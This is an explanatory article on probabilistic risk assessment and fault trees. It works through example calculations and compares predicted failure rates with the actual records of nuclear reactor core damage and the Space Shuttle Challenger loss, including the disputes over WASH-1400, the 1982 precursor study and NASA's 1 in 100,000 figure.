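# Underestimated Failure Probabilities in Fault-Tree and Probabilistic Risk Assessments

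## How does a fault tree turn component failures into a probability of disaster?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment, is a method for calculating how often a complex system will fail badly, based on the probabilities of the smaller events that could lead to the failure. Engineers use it for nuclear reactors, spacecraft and other systems where an accident would do great harm and very few accidents have happened. It is meant to answer what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces those questions to a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan. The Reactor Safety Study itself, published in 1975, was the first full-scope use of the method.

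The probability of a common event can be estimated by counting, without a fault tree. If a type of pump has failed to start 100 times in 10,000 attempts, its failure probability is about 1 in 100. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) limits direct counting to events abundant enough to give a reliable ratio, and severe reactor accidents are far too rare for that. So the engineer breaks the accident down into events that happen often enough to count, or that an expert can at least judge, and then combines their probabilities.

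The best-known tool for this is the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from one failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a manual for aircraft designers, traces the idea to Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962 and its first successful use to the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns invented it to evaluate the missile's launch control system for the Air Force. The nuclear industry took up fault trees later in the 1960s.

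### Working forwards from the first fault

A risk assessment usually begins with a different diagram, the event tree, which works forwards from an initiating event, a fault or outside shock that could start an accident. The tree branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works.

In a hypothetical reactor, normal cooling stops about once in 10 years. Two backup pumps should then start, and either one is enough. Each fails to start 1 time in 100. If both fail, an operator can open a valve by hand to bring in water from elsewhere, but in the rush fails to do so 1 time in 10. The event tree has three outcomes: at least one pump starts, both pumps fail but the operator opens the valve, or both pumps and the operator fail.

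| After normal cooling stops | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pump starts | 0.1 × 0.9999 | 0.09999 |
| Both pumps fail, operator succeeds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Both pumps fail, operator fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The last row is the accident, with a frequency of 1 in a million per year. The middle row is a precursor, a real event that completes part of an accident sequence but stops short of the accident. It should occur nine times as often as the accident.

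A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The result is a frequency, the expected number of events per unit of time. A probability has no units, though people often confuse the two, according to the NRC glossary. The difference is harmless when the number is tiny. In a real assessment, the engineer calculates the core damage frequency by adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in damage to the reactor's core.

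The accident record is a weak check on estimates of core damage frequency. A hundred reactors running for ten years make 1,000 reactor-years. If the true core damage frequency were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one would expect 0.1 accidents in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be about 90%. At 1 in a million, that chance would be 99.9%, so ten years without an accident would do little to distinguish between the two frequencies, even though they differ by a factor of 100.

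Each probability in the table has to be conditional on all the events before it in the chain, as NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains. The second pump's probability should be the chance that it fails given that normal cooling has stopped and the first pump has just failed. If we write 0.01 for both pumps, we assume that the first failure doesn't change the chance of the second, which is called the independence assumption.

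### Working backwards to the parts

In the event tree, "both pumps fail" is a single step. To find its probability, the engineer draws a fault tree, with the failure at the top and its causes underneath, joined by logic gates. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them do. Boeing's rule is to use an OR gate if an event would by itself cause the next event up, and otherwise to work out which events are necessary and sufficient and join them with an AND gate.

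In probabilities, for two inputs A and B:

- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which is P(A) × P(B) if the two are independent.
- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

In a slightly more realistic example, both pumps run off one electrical supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000. Pump 1 does not run if it breaks (A) or the supply fails (S). Pump 2 does not run if it breaks (B) or the supply fails. The top event is "(A or S) and (B or S)".

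Multiplying this out gives four combinations: A with B, A with S, S with B, and S with itself. S alone is enough to stop both pumps, so the combinations of S with A or B add nothing. That leaves two minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just enough to cause the failure at the top. One is the supply failing, and the other is both pumps breaking.

The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities in it (again assuming independence), and the usual estimate for the top event is the sum over all the minimal cut sets:

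P(top) ≈ P(S) + P(A) × P(B) = 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011

The supply accounts for ten-elevenths of that. Using the new figure in the event tree raises the accident frequency from 1 in a million to 11 in a million per year. Multiplying the two pumps' total failure probabilities, 0.011 × 0.011, would have given 0.000121, about nine times too low. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe how an analyst can make this mistake by accident. If the analyst enters the same supply under two names, one beneath each pump, the software treats its failure as two separate failures.

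Adding the cut-set probabilities is an approximation, called the rare-event approximation, because it counts twice the occasions when two cut sets happen at once. With numbers this small the error is negligible (the exact answer here is 0.0010999). Stamatelatos and colleagues put the accuracy at 10% or better when the individual probabilities are below 0.1. Above that, the error grows quickly. Two independent cut sets with a probability of 0.4 each add up to 0.8, but the true chance of at least one is 0.64. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, similarly cautions in its *CSA Tutorial* (2026) that a closely related formula can cause significant double counting when likely events recur in many cut sets.

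So the sum errs on the high side. Large trees can have more than a million cut sets, though, and the software discards those with probabilities below some cutoff, such as 1 in a trillion, which lowers the total slightly. Neither effect matters much in ordinary engineering use. An assessment on the scale of the Space Shuttle's can involve tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees, yet in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the events at the bottom of the tree accounted for more than 90% of the probability at the top. The accuracy of the result therefore depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to those events.

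### Where the input numbers come from

For many parts, engineers start from a failure rate λ, in failures per hour. If the rate is constant, the probability of failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt when λt is small. The best source for λ is the history of the same part in the same use. If that is unavailable, engineers turn to data on similar parts, then to laboratory tests, supplier data and databases, and finally to standard handbooks. For human errors, they often rely on expert opinion because the available data do not fit the situation.

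A rate found in this way is uncertain, sometimes very uncertain, so analysts commonly give it a lognormal distribution instead of a single value. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve when drawn on a logarithmic scale, and it is defined by its median and its error factor. The true rate is equally likely to be above or below the median. The error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, and dividing the median by the error factor gives the 5th percentile.

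The NASA guide includes some of the data behind a Shuttle assessment. It gives the leak rate of a burst disk, a small pressure-relief seal, as a median of 6.58 per million hours with an error factor of 15. The 90% range therefore runs from about 0.4 to 99 per million hours, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. The same table lists no failures and no hours of exposure for the part, so the rate can hardly have come from counting the part's own failures.

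The mean, or average, of such a distribution lies above the median, because the high values are so much further away than the low ones. The formula is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), with σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

and for the burst disk it gives 25.5 in a million, almost four times the median. Over a mission of 217.5 hours the mean rate comes to a leak probability of about 0.0055. Anyone comparing two assessments has to know whether each reports means or medians, since with wide uncertainties the choice alone can shift the answer severalfold.

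Multiplying mean failure probabilities can also understate the risk when similar parts share the same unknown probability. Suppose our two backup pumps are the same model, with a mean failure probability of 0.01 and an error factor of 10. The true probability is unknown but the same for both, so if the model is unreliable, both pumps are. The average of the squared probability is then about seven times the square of the average, which raises the accident frequency in the basic example from 1 to about 7 in a million, even though the mean for a single pump is still 0.01. For this reason, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend that analysts link the uncertainties of similar parts whose estimates come from the same data.

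### Where the answer can go wrong

The arithmetic behind the basic example's 1 in a million is right, so any error must lie in what went into the calculation.

The pumps may also share a cause of failure that is missing from the tree. The electrical supply was easy to handle because the tree included it. Trees usually leave out causes such as a batch of faulty seals or a technician who misaligned both pumps. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, and many of them model it with a beta factor, the share of a part's failures that also disable its redundant backups. If the second pump always failed whenever the first did, the accident frequency would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure. The true frequency is somewhere between the two figures. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that ignoring common causes can produce a "significant underestimate".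 Failures at different steps of the accident can also depend on each other. Whatever stopped the normal cooling may have damaged the pumps as well, and a crew that has just missed one action is more likely to miss the next.

A shared cause can also make an accident less likely. Under an OR gate, any single failure is enough to cause the accident, and a shared cause makes failures coincide that would otherwise have happened on separate occasions, so the chance of at least one failure goes down. But safety systems rely on redundancy, so the failures that matter most usually sit under AND gates, where assuming independence is optimistic.

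The inputs may be too high or too low. If each pump fails 3 times in 100, the accident frequency is nine times the calculated value; if it fails 3 times in 1,000, the frequency is about one-eleventh of that value. The calculation multiplies the pump failure probability by itself, so any error in it is squared. Analysts often use a deliberately pessimistic figure for human error to see whether it affects the total. If nobody later refines that figure, the overestimate stays in the result.

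The analyst may also have missed a route to the accident. Suppose a flood that would drown both pumps and cut off the operator's valve comes once in 100,000 years, and the analyst did not think of floods. The true frequency is then 11 in a million, and studying the pumps more carefully would not have revealed the error. Completeness is the extent to which an assessment includes every scenario that contributes materially to the risk. A fault tree is not necessarily complete, since by the NASA guide's definition it covers only those faults "assessed to be realistic by the analyst". Analysts also deliberately leave out some errors. They generally do not model people doing something harmful that no procedure called for, because such errors have no obvious limit and their probabilities are hard to estimate.

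This difficulty arose before the fault tree existed. In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, where General Electric ran reactors that made plutonium for American weapons, proposed to estimate the probability of disaster by examining each link in a "chain of events" and combining the results. Eight months later, Bartel reports, the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures this way. Its failure data were in the wrong form, its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields, and its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure.

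Leaving out a path to the accident always makes the estimate too low, since each path can only add to the total. But crews sometimes prevent accidents in ways that the tree does not contain, and leaving these out makes the estimate too high. In our example, an analyst who forgot the operator's valve would have reported 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too high.

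## Have reactor cores been damaged more often than predicted?

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor had first started up a year earlier. The backup pumps could not deliver water because valves in their lines were closed. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its coolant. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply. The core overheated and partly melted.

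Four years earlier, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) had estimated the median frequency of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American light-water reactors (which use ordinary water, as nearly all American power reactors do) ran for 432 reactor-years between 1969 and 1979. At the WASH-1400 rate, the expected number of core melts in that time was about 0.02.

Whether WASH-1400 foresaw this type of accident depends on how specifically the accident is described. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, written when he was the NRC's director of research, held that a risk assessment could readily predict the sequence of system failures, from the loss of feedwater to the open relief valve to inadequate cooling. The assessments handled the operators' part badly. The operators shut down working equipment, an error of commission, which is a kind of human error that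 analysts generally leave out. The sequence was therefore known, but one step in it was far more likely than the models assumed.

### The precursor study of 1982

One accident provides little evidence, so the NRC also studied near-accidents. An outside review group had recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse real events the way WASH-1400 had analysed hypothetical ones, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory began the work in June 1979. American plants must report equipment failures and unusual events to the NRC. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 such reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 as precursors to severe core damage.

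For each precursor, the analysts drew an event tree, treated the failures that had occurred as certain, and used estimated probabilities for the remaining safeguards. In the hypothetical reactor described earlier, a day on which normal cooling stops and both pumps fail would score 0.1, the chance that the operator then fails too. When the crew could have repaired a failed system in time, the analysts counted it as 0.1 of a failure if the repair was easy from the control room and 0.5 if someone had to go to the equipment.

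Fifty-two precursors scored 1 in 1,000 or more, which Minarick and Kukielka called significant. Three scored far higher than the rest. Three Mile Island scored 1 because its core was damaged. A 1975 fire among the control cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama scored 0.39, and a 1978 loss of instrument power at Rancho Seco in California scored 0.25.

Adding the scores of the relevant events and dividing by 432 reactor-years gave between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 median. Three Mile Island alone accounts for 2.3 per 1,000 (1/432), about half of the upper figure. William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge that did the work, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100.

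### Where the gap came from

Many of the failure rates that Minarick and Kukielka derived from the reports agreed with WASH-1400 within a factor of 10. For the loss of outside electrical power, the rates were almost identical, at 0.041 and 0.04 per year. The final answers could still be far apart because errors in the steps of a sequence multiply. If three steps are each estimated four times too low, the estimate for the whole sequence is 64 times too low.

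A calculation in Minogue's letter roughly separates two causes of the gap. It applies the precursor study's failure rates to ordinary event trees for pressurised-water reactors, the more common American type, and ignores the combinations of failures that had actually happened. This gives 6.7 per 10,000 reactor-years, about 13 times the WASH-1400 figure. Including those combinations raises it to 45 per 10,000, a further factor of seven, though the comparison is loose because the higher figure covers all the reactors. So part of the gap comes from systems failing more often than WASH-1400 assumed, and part comes from failures that happened together.

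The largest disagreement over a single system concerned auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply that failed at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 had a median failure probability of 3.7 in 100,000 each time the system was called on, with an upper bound of 30 in 100,000. The precursor study had 110 in 100,000, thirty times the median. That rate rested on only eight events, which Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, reproduce:

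| Plant | Year | What disabled the backup feedwater | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey Point 4 | 1973 | Fuses never installed, pumps did not start automatically | 0.1 |
| Point Beach 1 | 1974 | Clogged strainers | 1.0 |
| Turkey Point 3 | 1974 | Pump packings too tight, controller fault | 1.0 |
| Kewaunee | 1975 | Clogged strainers | 1.0 |
| Davis-Besse 1 | 1977 | Mechanical binding and blown fuses | 1.0 |
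| Farley 1 | 1978 | One pump did not start, bypass valves open | 0.5 |
| Rancho Seco | 1978 | Instrument power failure | 1.0 |
| Three Mile Island 2 | 1979 | Closed valves | 0.5 |

The total is only 6.1 failures, but chance would normally shift a count of six by a factor of two or three, and the gap is a factor of thirty. In most of these events, a single mistake or defect disabled several pumps at once, so even the part of the gap that looks like a misjudged probability for one step came largely from shared causes within that step. Minogue also attributed the significant differences between the two kinds of estimate to correlated failures and "subtle interactions" that the risk assessments of the time could not model. An NRC ranking of auxiliary feedwater systems by design did not identify the unreliable ones either. More than half of the events behind the rate occurred at Westinghouse plants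 that the ranking had rated as rather reliable.

The existing models omitted some precursors. At Rancho Seco the reactor was cooled too fast, which can crack a hot pressure vessel, and Minogue thought this was arguably a new class of accident. According to Basin and colleagues, Oyster Creek's own unpublished risk assessment did not include the loss of feedwater that occurred there in 1979. But Minogue concluded that most of the precursors followed sequences an analyst could have predicted, though no analyst could be expected to list every way a component might fail.

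Part of the gap may come from a difference in definitions. WASH-1400 estimated the probability of core melt, while the precursor study estimated that of severe core damage, which includes less serious accidents. Duke Power, a utility that ran three of the reactors in the study, estimated that severe core damage was about 10 times as likely as core melt. If that is right, the precursor estimate was only 3 to 9 times as high as WASH-1400's after adjusting for the definitions. The difference in definitions does not explain the Three Mile Island accident, however, because part of the core there did melt.

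### The dispute over the 1982 estimate

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body, reviewed the study within months and concluded that it overstated the frequency by a factor of 30. INPO's reviewers objected that the event trees left out equipment that could have helped, that the failure rates were too pessimistic, and that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising. Minogue's staff found that the factor of 30 came from leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the other scores. When they compared like with like, the two sets of figures differed by a factor of 4 to 7.

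| | Precursor study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, all events | 45 | 7.6 |
| The same, ordinary event trees, pressurised-water reactors only | 6.7 | 1.5 |

INPO counted an accident that had happened as 0.27 of an accident by spreading it over about 1,500 reactor-years of experience in the non-communist world up to 1982. This was unfair because INPO had not searched the extra years for precursors. INPO's review for the industry lowered the precursor estimate, but its total of 7.6 per 10,000 reactor-years is still 15 times the median that WASH-1400 predicted in 1975.

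The Browns Ferry fire shows how two competent teams could differ by a factor of a hundred over a single event. The fire knocked out power and control circuits for much of the cooling equipment. To lose the core, the plant would have had to lose its high-pressure water supply and then either fail to bring the pressure down or fail to pump in water at low pressure. The teams used much the same tree with different numbers:

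- Precursor study: 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33, with other branches bringing the total to 0.39.
- INPO: 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0035.

Both probabilities have some support. The water stayed at least 1.2 metres above the fuel, and the operators had several other ways of pumping in water that they did not need to use. But they lost control of the relief valves for more than three hours that evening, which left only some small pumps able to feed the reactor. The fire ended without core damage, but we cannot tell from that which probability was right. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety observed that "subjective judgment plays a considerable role" in precursor studies, as it does in risk assessment generally, and expected large differences to remain even if both teams used identical trees.

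Basin and colleagues worked on a separate team at Science Applications, the contractor that had employed Minarick and Kukielka. They found the ranking of events reasonable but did not trust the overall frequency, which they called a semi-quantitative indicator. They thought comparing it with a risk assessment had no real meaning, because a risk assessment describes one plant, while the indicator averages many different plants over years when their equipment was changing. An NRC office added that a few bad plants could dominate such an average.

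Both points are fair when estimating the risk at a particular reactor. They matter less when estimating the core damage rate for American reactors as a group, since the bad plants are part of the group. The raw accident count, one in 432 reactor-years, doesn't depend on any of the disputed modelling.

After the reviews, Oak Ridge and Science Applications lowered their range slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000. Minogue compared this with the average of the risk assessments published by then, which was about 3 per 10,000, or six times the WASH-1400 median. He thought the two were "not inconsistent" if one excluded Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco from the record, because the NRC had since required changes to stop them happening again. Excluding them is a reasonable way to estimate future risk if the changes worked, but a poor way to test the old predictions, because it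 removes the events whose probability those predictions had underestimated.

### The fall after 1979

The NRC expected the frequency to drop. In the memorandum *Board Notification*, Purple (1982) warned the boards then licensing new plants that the precursor estimate was much higher than those of past studies. He added that modifications the NRC had already required should mitigate about 85% of the estimated risk. Reducing the original range by 85% gives 2.6 to 6.8 per 10,000.

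The estimate for the next two years was lower still. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the follow-up report for 1980 and 1981, covers 58 precursors. That is about as many per reactor-year as before, but they were less serious. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, a history of the programme, gives the average core damage frequency as 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, against 23 per 10,000 for 1969 to 1979. Some of this fall reflects two years without an accident. Oak Ridge also cautioned that not all the decreases in individual failure rates were statistically significant.

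Later reports stopped giving a fleet-wide frequency, but Sattison's tables allow a crude estimate. They sort precursors into bands according to the probability that each would have gone on to core damage. From 1993 to 1997 there were 54 precursors, whose probabilities add up to about 0.003 if all were at the bottom of their bands and about 0.03 if all were at the top. With a little over 100 American reactors, five years is roughly 500 reactor-years, so the implied frequency is between 6 and 60 per million reactor-years. The WASH-1400 median of 50 per million falls inside that range.

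This is weaker support for WASH-1400 than it looks. Sattison warns against drawing overall risk trends from these reports, because the NRC kept changing the criteria for selecting events and the models for scoring them. From 1994 the scores also came from plant-specific fault trees. Each score relies on the model's probabilities for the steps that did not happen, so if the model understates shared causes of failure, the score will be too low.

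### Counting accidents only

Counting only accidents avoids the argument over near misses but leaves very few cases. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When m accidents are expected, the chance of exactly k is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, and the chance of none is e^(−m).

U.S. reactors had run for 432 reactor-years by the end of 1979. At the WASH-1400 rate of 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents, m, is 432 / 20,000 = 0.0216, and the chance of at least one is about 2%. One accident in 432 reactor-years is consistent with true rates from about 1 in 8,400 to 1 in 90 per reactor-year (a 90% interval). That excludes 1 in 20,000, though not by a wide margin. The choice of period also favors critics of WASH-1400, because people made the count just after an accident.

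No American power reactor has had a severe core damage accident since 1979. With about 100 reactors operating, the 45 years from 1980 to 2024 amount to about 4,500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 432, about ten accidents would have been expected, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 3 in 100,000. The rate in those years was therefore almost certainly lower than 1 in 432. Reactors may not have become safer, though, because the true rate before 1979 may also have been lower. If the rate was constant and exactly one accident occurred in the full 4,900 reactor-years, it had a 9% chance of falling in the first 432. The less serious precursors are better evidence of improvement.

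*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counts 3 to 5 core damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The events are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where a tsunami led to core damage in three reactors, which can count as one event or three. Risk assessments for individual light-water reactors give core damage frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and lower for some new or heavily upgraded plants. Even at the highest frequency in that range, one would expect about one event.

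The table below uses 15,000 reactor-years for the world, the figure most favorable to the predictions. For the later period, it subtracts the 1,500 reactor-years that INPO counted up to 1982. Chernobyl's reactor was a graphite-moderated Soviet design, so the rows without it come closer to covering only light-water reactors. Their reactor-years still include other types, so the true rate for light-water reactors would be somewhat higher.

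| Record | Reactor-years | Accidents | Per 10,000 reactor-years | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Same, if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1969–1979 | 432 | 1 | 23 | 2% | 4% |
| US, 1969–2024 | 4,900 | 1 | 2.0 | 22% | 39% |
| World to 2011, no Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 15,000 | 2 | 1.3 | 17% | 44% |
| World to 2011, with Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 15,000 | 3 | 2.0 | 4% | 19% |
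| World to 2011, no Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 15,000 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.7% | 7% |
| World to 2011, with Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 15,000 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.1% | 2% |
| World 1983–2011, no Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 13,500 | 1 | 0.7 | 49% | 74% |
| World 1983–2011, no Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 13,500 | 3 | 2.2 | 3% | 15% |

Whether Fukushima counts as one event or three depends on the calculation. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, and the expected number of damaged cores is the sum over all reactors whether or not they fail together, so the rate should count all three damaged cores. The chances in the last two columns come from the Poisson formula, which assumes independent accidents, but the three accidents at Fukushima had a common cause. Counting three cores in those columns therefore makes the predictions look worse than they should. It is most sensible to take the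 rate from the rows that count Fukushima as three and the chances from the rows that count it as one.

On that reading, light-water reactors have had core damage about 2.7 times per 10,000 reactor-years. This is five times the WASH-1400 median and nearly three times the pessimistic end of the plant-specific assessments. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would still be a 44% chance of an accident record at least this bad. The counts are strong evidence against only the more optimistic claims. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more separate accidents would be about 1%.

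Ending the count in 2011 has the same problem as ending it in 1979. Roughly 400 reactors ran worldwide from 2012 to 2024, which adds about 5,000 reactor-years without core damage. That brings the total to about 20,000 reactor-years and lowers the rate for light-water reactors, counting each damaged core separately, to 2 per 10,000 reactor-years.

### Estimates from the record of losses

Because few meltdowns have occurred, some researchers have also studied smaller accidents and extrapolated from them. This top-down approach starts from the losses and ignores the plant's components. Sornette and colleagues used Benjamin Sovacool's database of 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or cost more than $50,000. They found that the losses follow a power law, in which the probability of a loss of at least S falls in proportion to 1/S^0.7, so a loss ten times larger is only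 about five times rarer. Comparing this with the loss curves from WASH-1400 and similar studies, they concluded that those studies underestimated the frequency of events costing over a billion dollars by about a factor of 100.

They explain the power law with a simple model of a cascade. An accident at any stage goes on to the next with some probability, and each new stage multiplies the damage. If one accident in five moves on to the next stage and the damage grows tenfold each time, losses ten times larger are five times rarer, which is the observed pattern. The model shows that cascades could produce such a distribution, but not that the risk assessments went wrong by leaving cascades out.

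The factor of 100 also deserves some caution because the database covers nuclear facilities of all kinds and counts lost production as a cost, whereas the WASH-1400 curve describes 100 power reactors. An expensive shutdown can enter the database without being close to the kind of accident that WASH-1400 was meant to predict.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, repeated the exercise with 174 events from 1946 to 2014. They counted accidents costing at least $20 million and found that the yearly rate per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, dropping markedly after Chernobyl, to between 0.002 and 0.003. Sornette and colleagues had seen no significant change over time in the relative frequency of large and small losses, but with the larger dataset Wheatley and colleagues found a break around 1980. After that, the median loss fell from $283 million to $77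 million, while very large losses became relatively more common. Their exponent for the later period is about 0.55, so a loss ten times larger is only 3.5 times rarer. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the damage in the database, so any statement about the largest accidents depends heavily on one case.

Their forecasts attracted the most attention. The forecasts were for a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, one like Chernobyl within 27 years, and one like Fukushima within 50. Comparing these with core damage frequencies requires converting them to rates per reactor-year. A 50% chance in 10 years is a rate of 0.069 a year, or 1.7 per 10,000 reactor-years across 400 reactors. The same calculation gives 0.6 per 10,000 for Chernobyl and 0.35 for Fukushima. The Three Mile Island rate is between 2 and 17 times the frequencies in the plant-specific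 assessments, far less than 100 times. It is close to the rate from simply counting core damage accidents, as expected, since the same few accidents determine both.

Wheatley and colleagues report two replies from people who work on risk assessment. One is that the industry changes its reactors after each accident, so past accidents are evidence about plants that no longer exist. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty with every client who learns from experience, yet still price the risk. That answer is sound for frequent losses, where there are enough new cases to show how fast the rate is changing, but two or three meltdowns are too few to show this.

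The other reply is that the method is sound, and that the apparent gap arises because most assessments have a limited scope. Many cover only normal operation, or only faults that begin inside the plant, and Sornette and colleagues note that the assessments treat each reactor separately. On this view, the published frequencies were never estimates of the total risk, but Sornette and colleagues point out that people sometimes use them as such to support political decisions.

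## Where did NASA's 1 in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle come from?

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven astronauts on board. It was the 25th Shuttle flight. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, which help lift the Shuttle for its first two minutes, and had burned a hole in the main fuel tank. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared how likely different people at NASA had thought such a loss was.

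Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman argued for the engineers' figure, concluding that the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent" and that it was difficult to be more accurate. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

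An error of a factor of 1,000 would be far worse than anything in the reactor record, where core damage has been about five times as frequent as the WASH-1400 median. But it is evidence against fault trees only if the 1 in 100,000 came from one.

### Why NASA needed a number

NASA did not normally attach probabilities to Shuttle failures. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in a history of the Shuttle's risk assessments, trace this to the Apollo program, when pessimistic estimates turned the agency against numerical risk assessment. Its engineers relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, in which they took one part at a time and worked out what would happen if it failed. They ranked failures by severity, without estimating likelihood. A failure was Criticality 1 if it threatened the crew or the vehicle, 2 if it threatened the mission, and 3 if it was less serious. According to *The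 Challenger Disaster* (1989), an investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the policy of avoiding probabilities also meant that NASA did not gather the data needed for a numerical assessment. For example, it kept no running-time counters on Shuttle parts.

The exception was launches carrying plutonium. NASA planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter-bound spacecraft powered by plutonium generators, and a presidential directive required a White House safety review before any launch of nuclear material. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, with members from NASA, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon, had to estimate the chance that an accident would scatter the plutonium, so it needed to know the chance of a launch accident.

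A contractor, the J. H. Wiggins Company, produced the first estimate between 1979 and 1982. Wiggins found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the contract thought this too high for the Shuttle, because the record included motors that were 10 to 20 years old. It "decided to assume" a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, which is 17 to 29 times lower than the record. It added a second case of 1 in 10,000, citing improvements the makers had introduced so the boosters could carry people. Wiggins put the overall chance of losing a Shuttle during launch at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, with the boosters as the largest risk, so the result largely reflected the committee's assumptions.

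In 1983 Teledyne Energy Systems reviewed this work for the Air Force. Its analysts described the Wiggins figures as an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction". Their reanalysis of the launch data suggested a failure rate of about 1 in 100.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, reached a similar figure separately. He had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, since the count included the first few flights of new rockets. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. These rates are for one rocket, and the Shuttle has two. In a lecture, Feynman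 (1987) recalled Ullian telling the commission that he had put the danger at about 1 in 100, enough to justify the charges. Senior NASA officials had told Ullian that the Shuttle was too safe to need them and that the probability of failure was 1 in 100,000.

The nuclear safety panel settled on 1 in 1,000 for a booster failure, which was 100 times NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 but a tenth of the rate Teledyne had drawn from the historical record. The panel's three co-chairmen described the disagreement with NASA at a congressional hearing on 4 March 1986, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. They had raised the matter with the agency several times but could not "stretch" the data from 1,903 launches of solid-fuel rockets to match its figure. The dispute was still unresolved when Challenger was lost.

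### A rating on a worksheet

The 1 in 100,000 figure appears in NASA's own safety analysis for Galileo, *Space Shuttle Data for Planetary Mission RTG Safety Analysis*, which the agency's Houston center issued on 15 February 1985. According to IEEE Spectrum, the analysts went through worksheets listing the ways the Shuttle could fail and gave each one a probability level. They gave level 2 to a fracture in a booster's case or in the joints of the case. A separate table equated level 2 with a chance of 1 in 100,000 and the word "remote", which it defined as so unlikely that one can assume the hazard will never occur.

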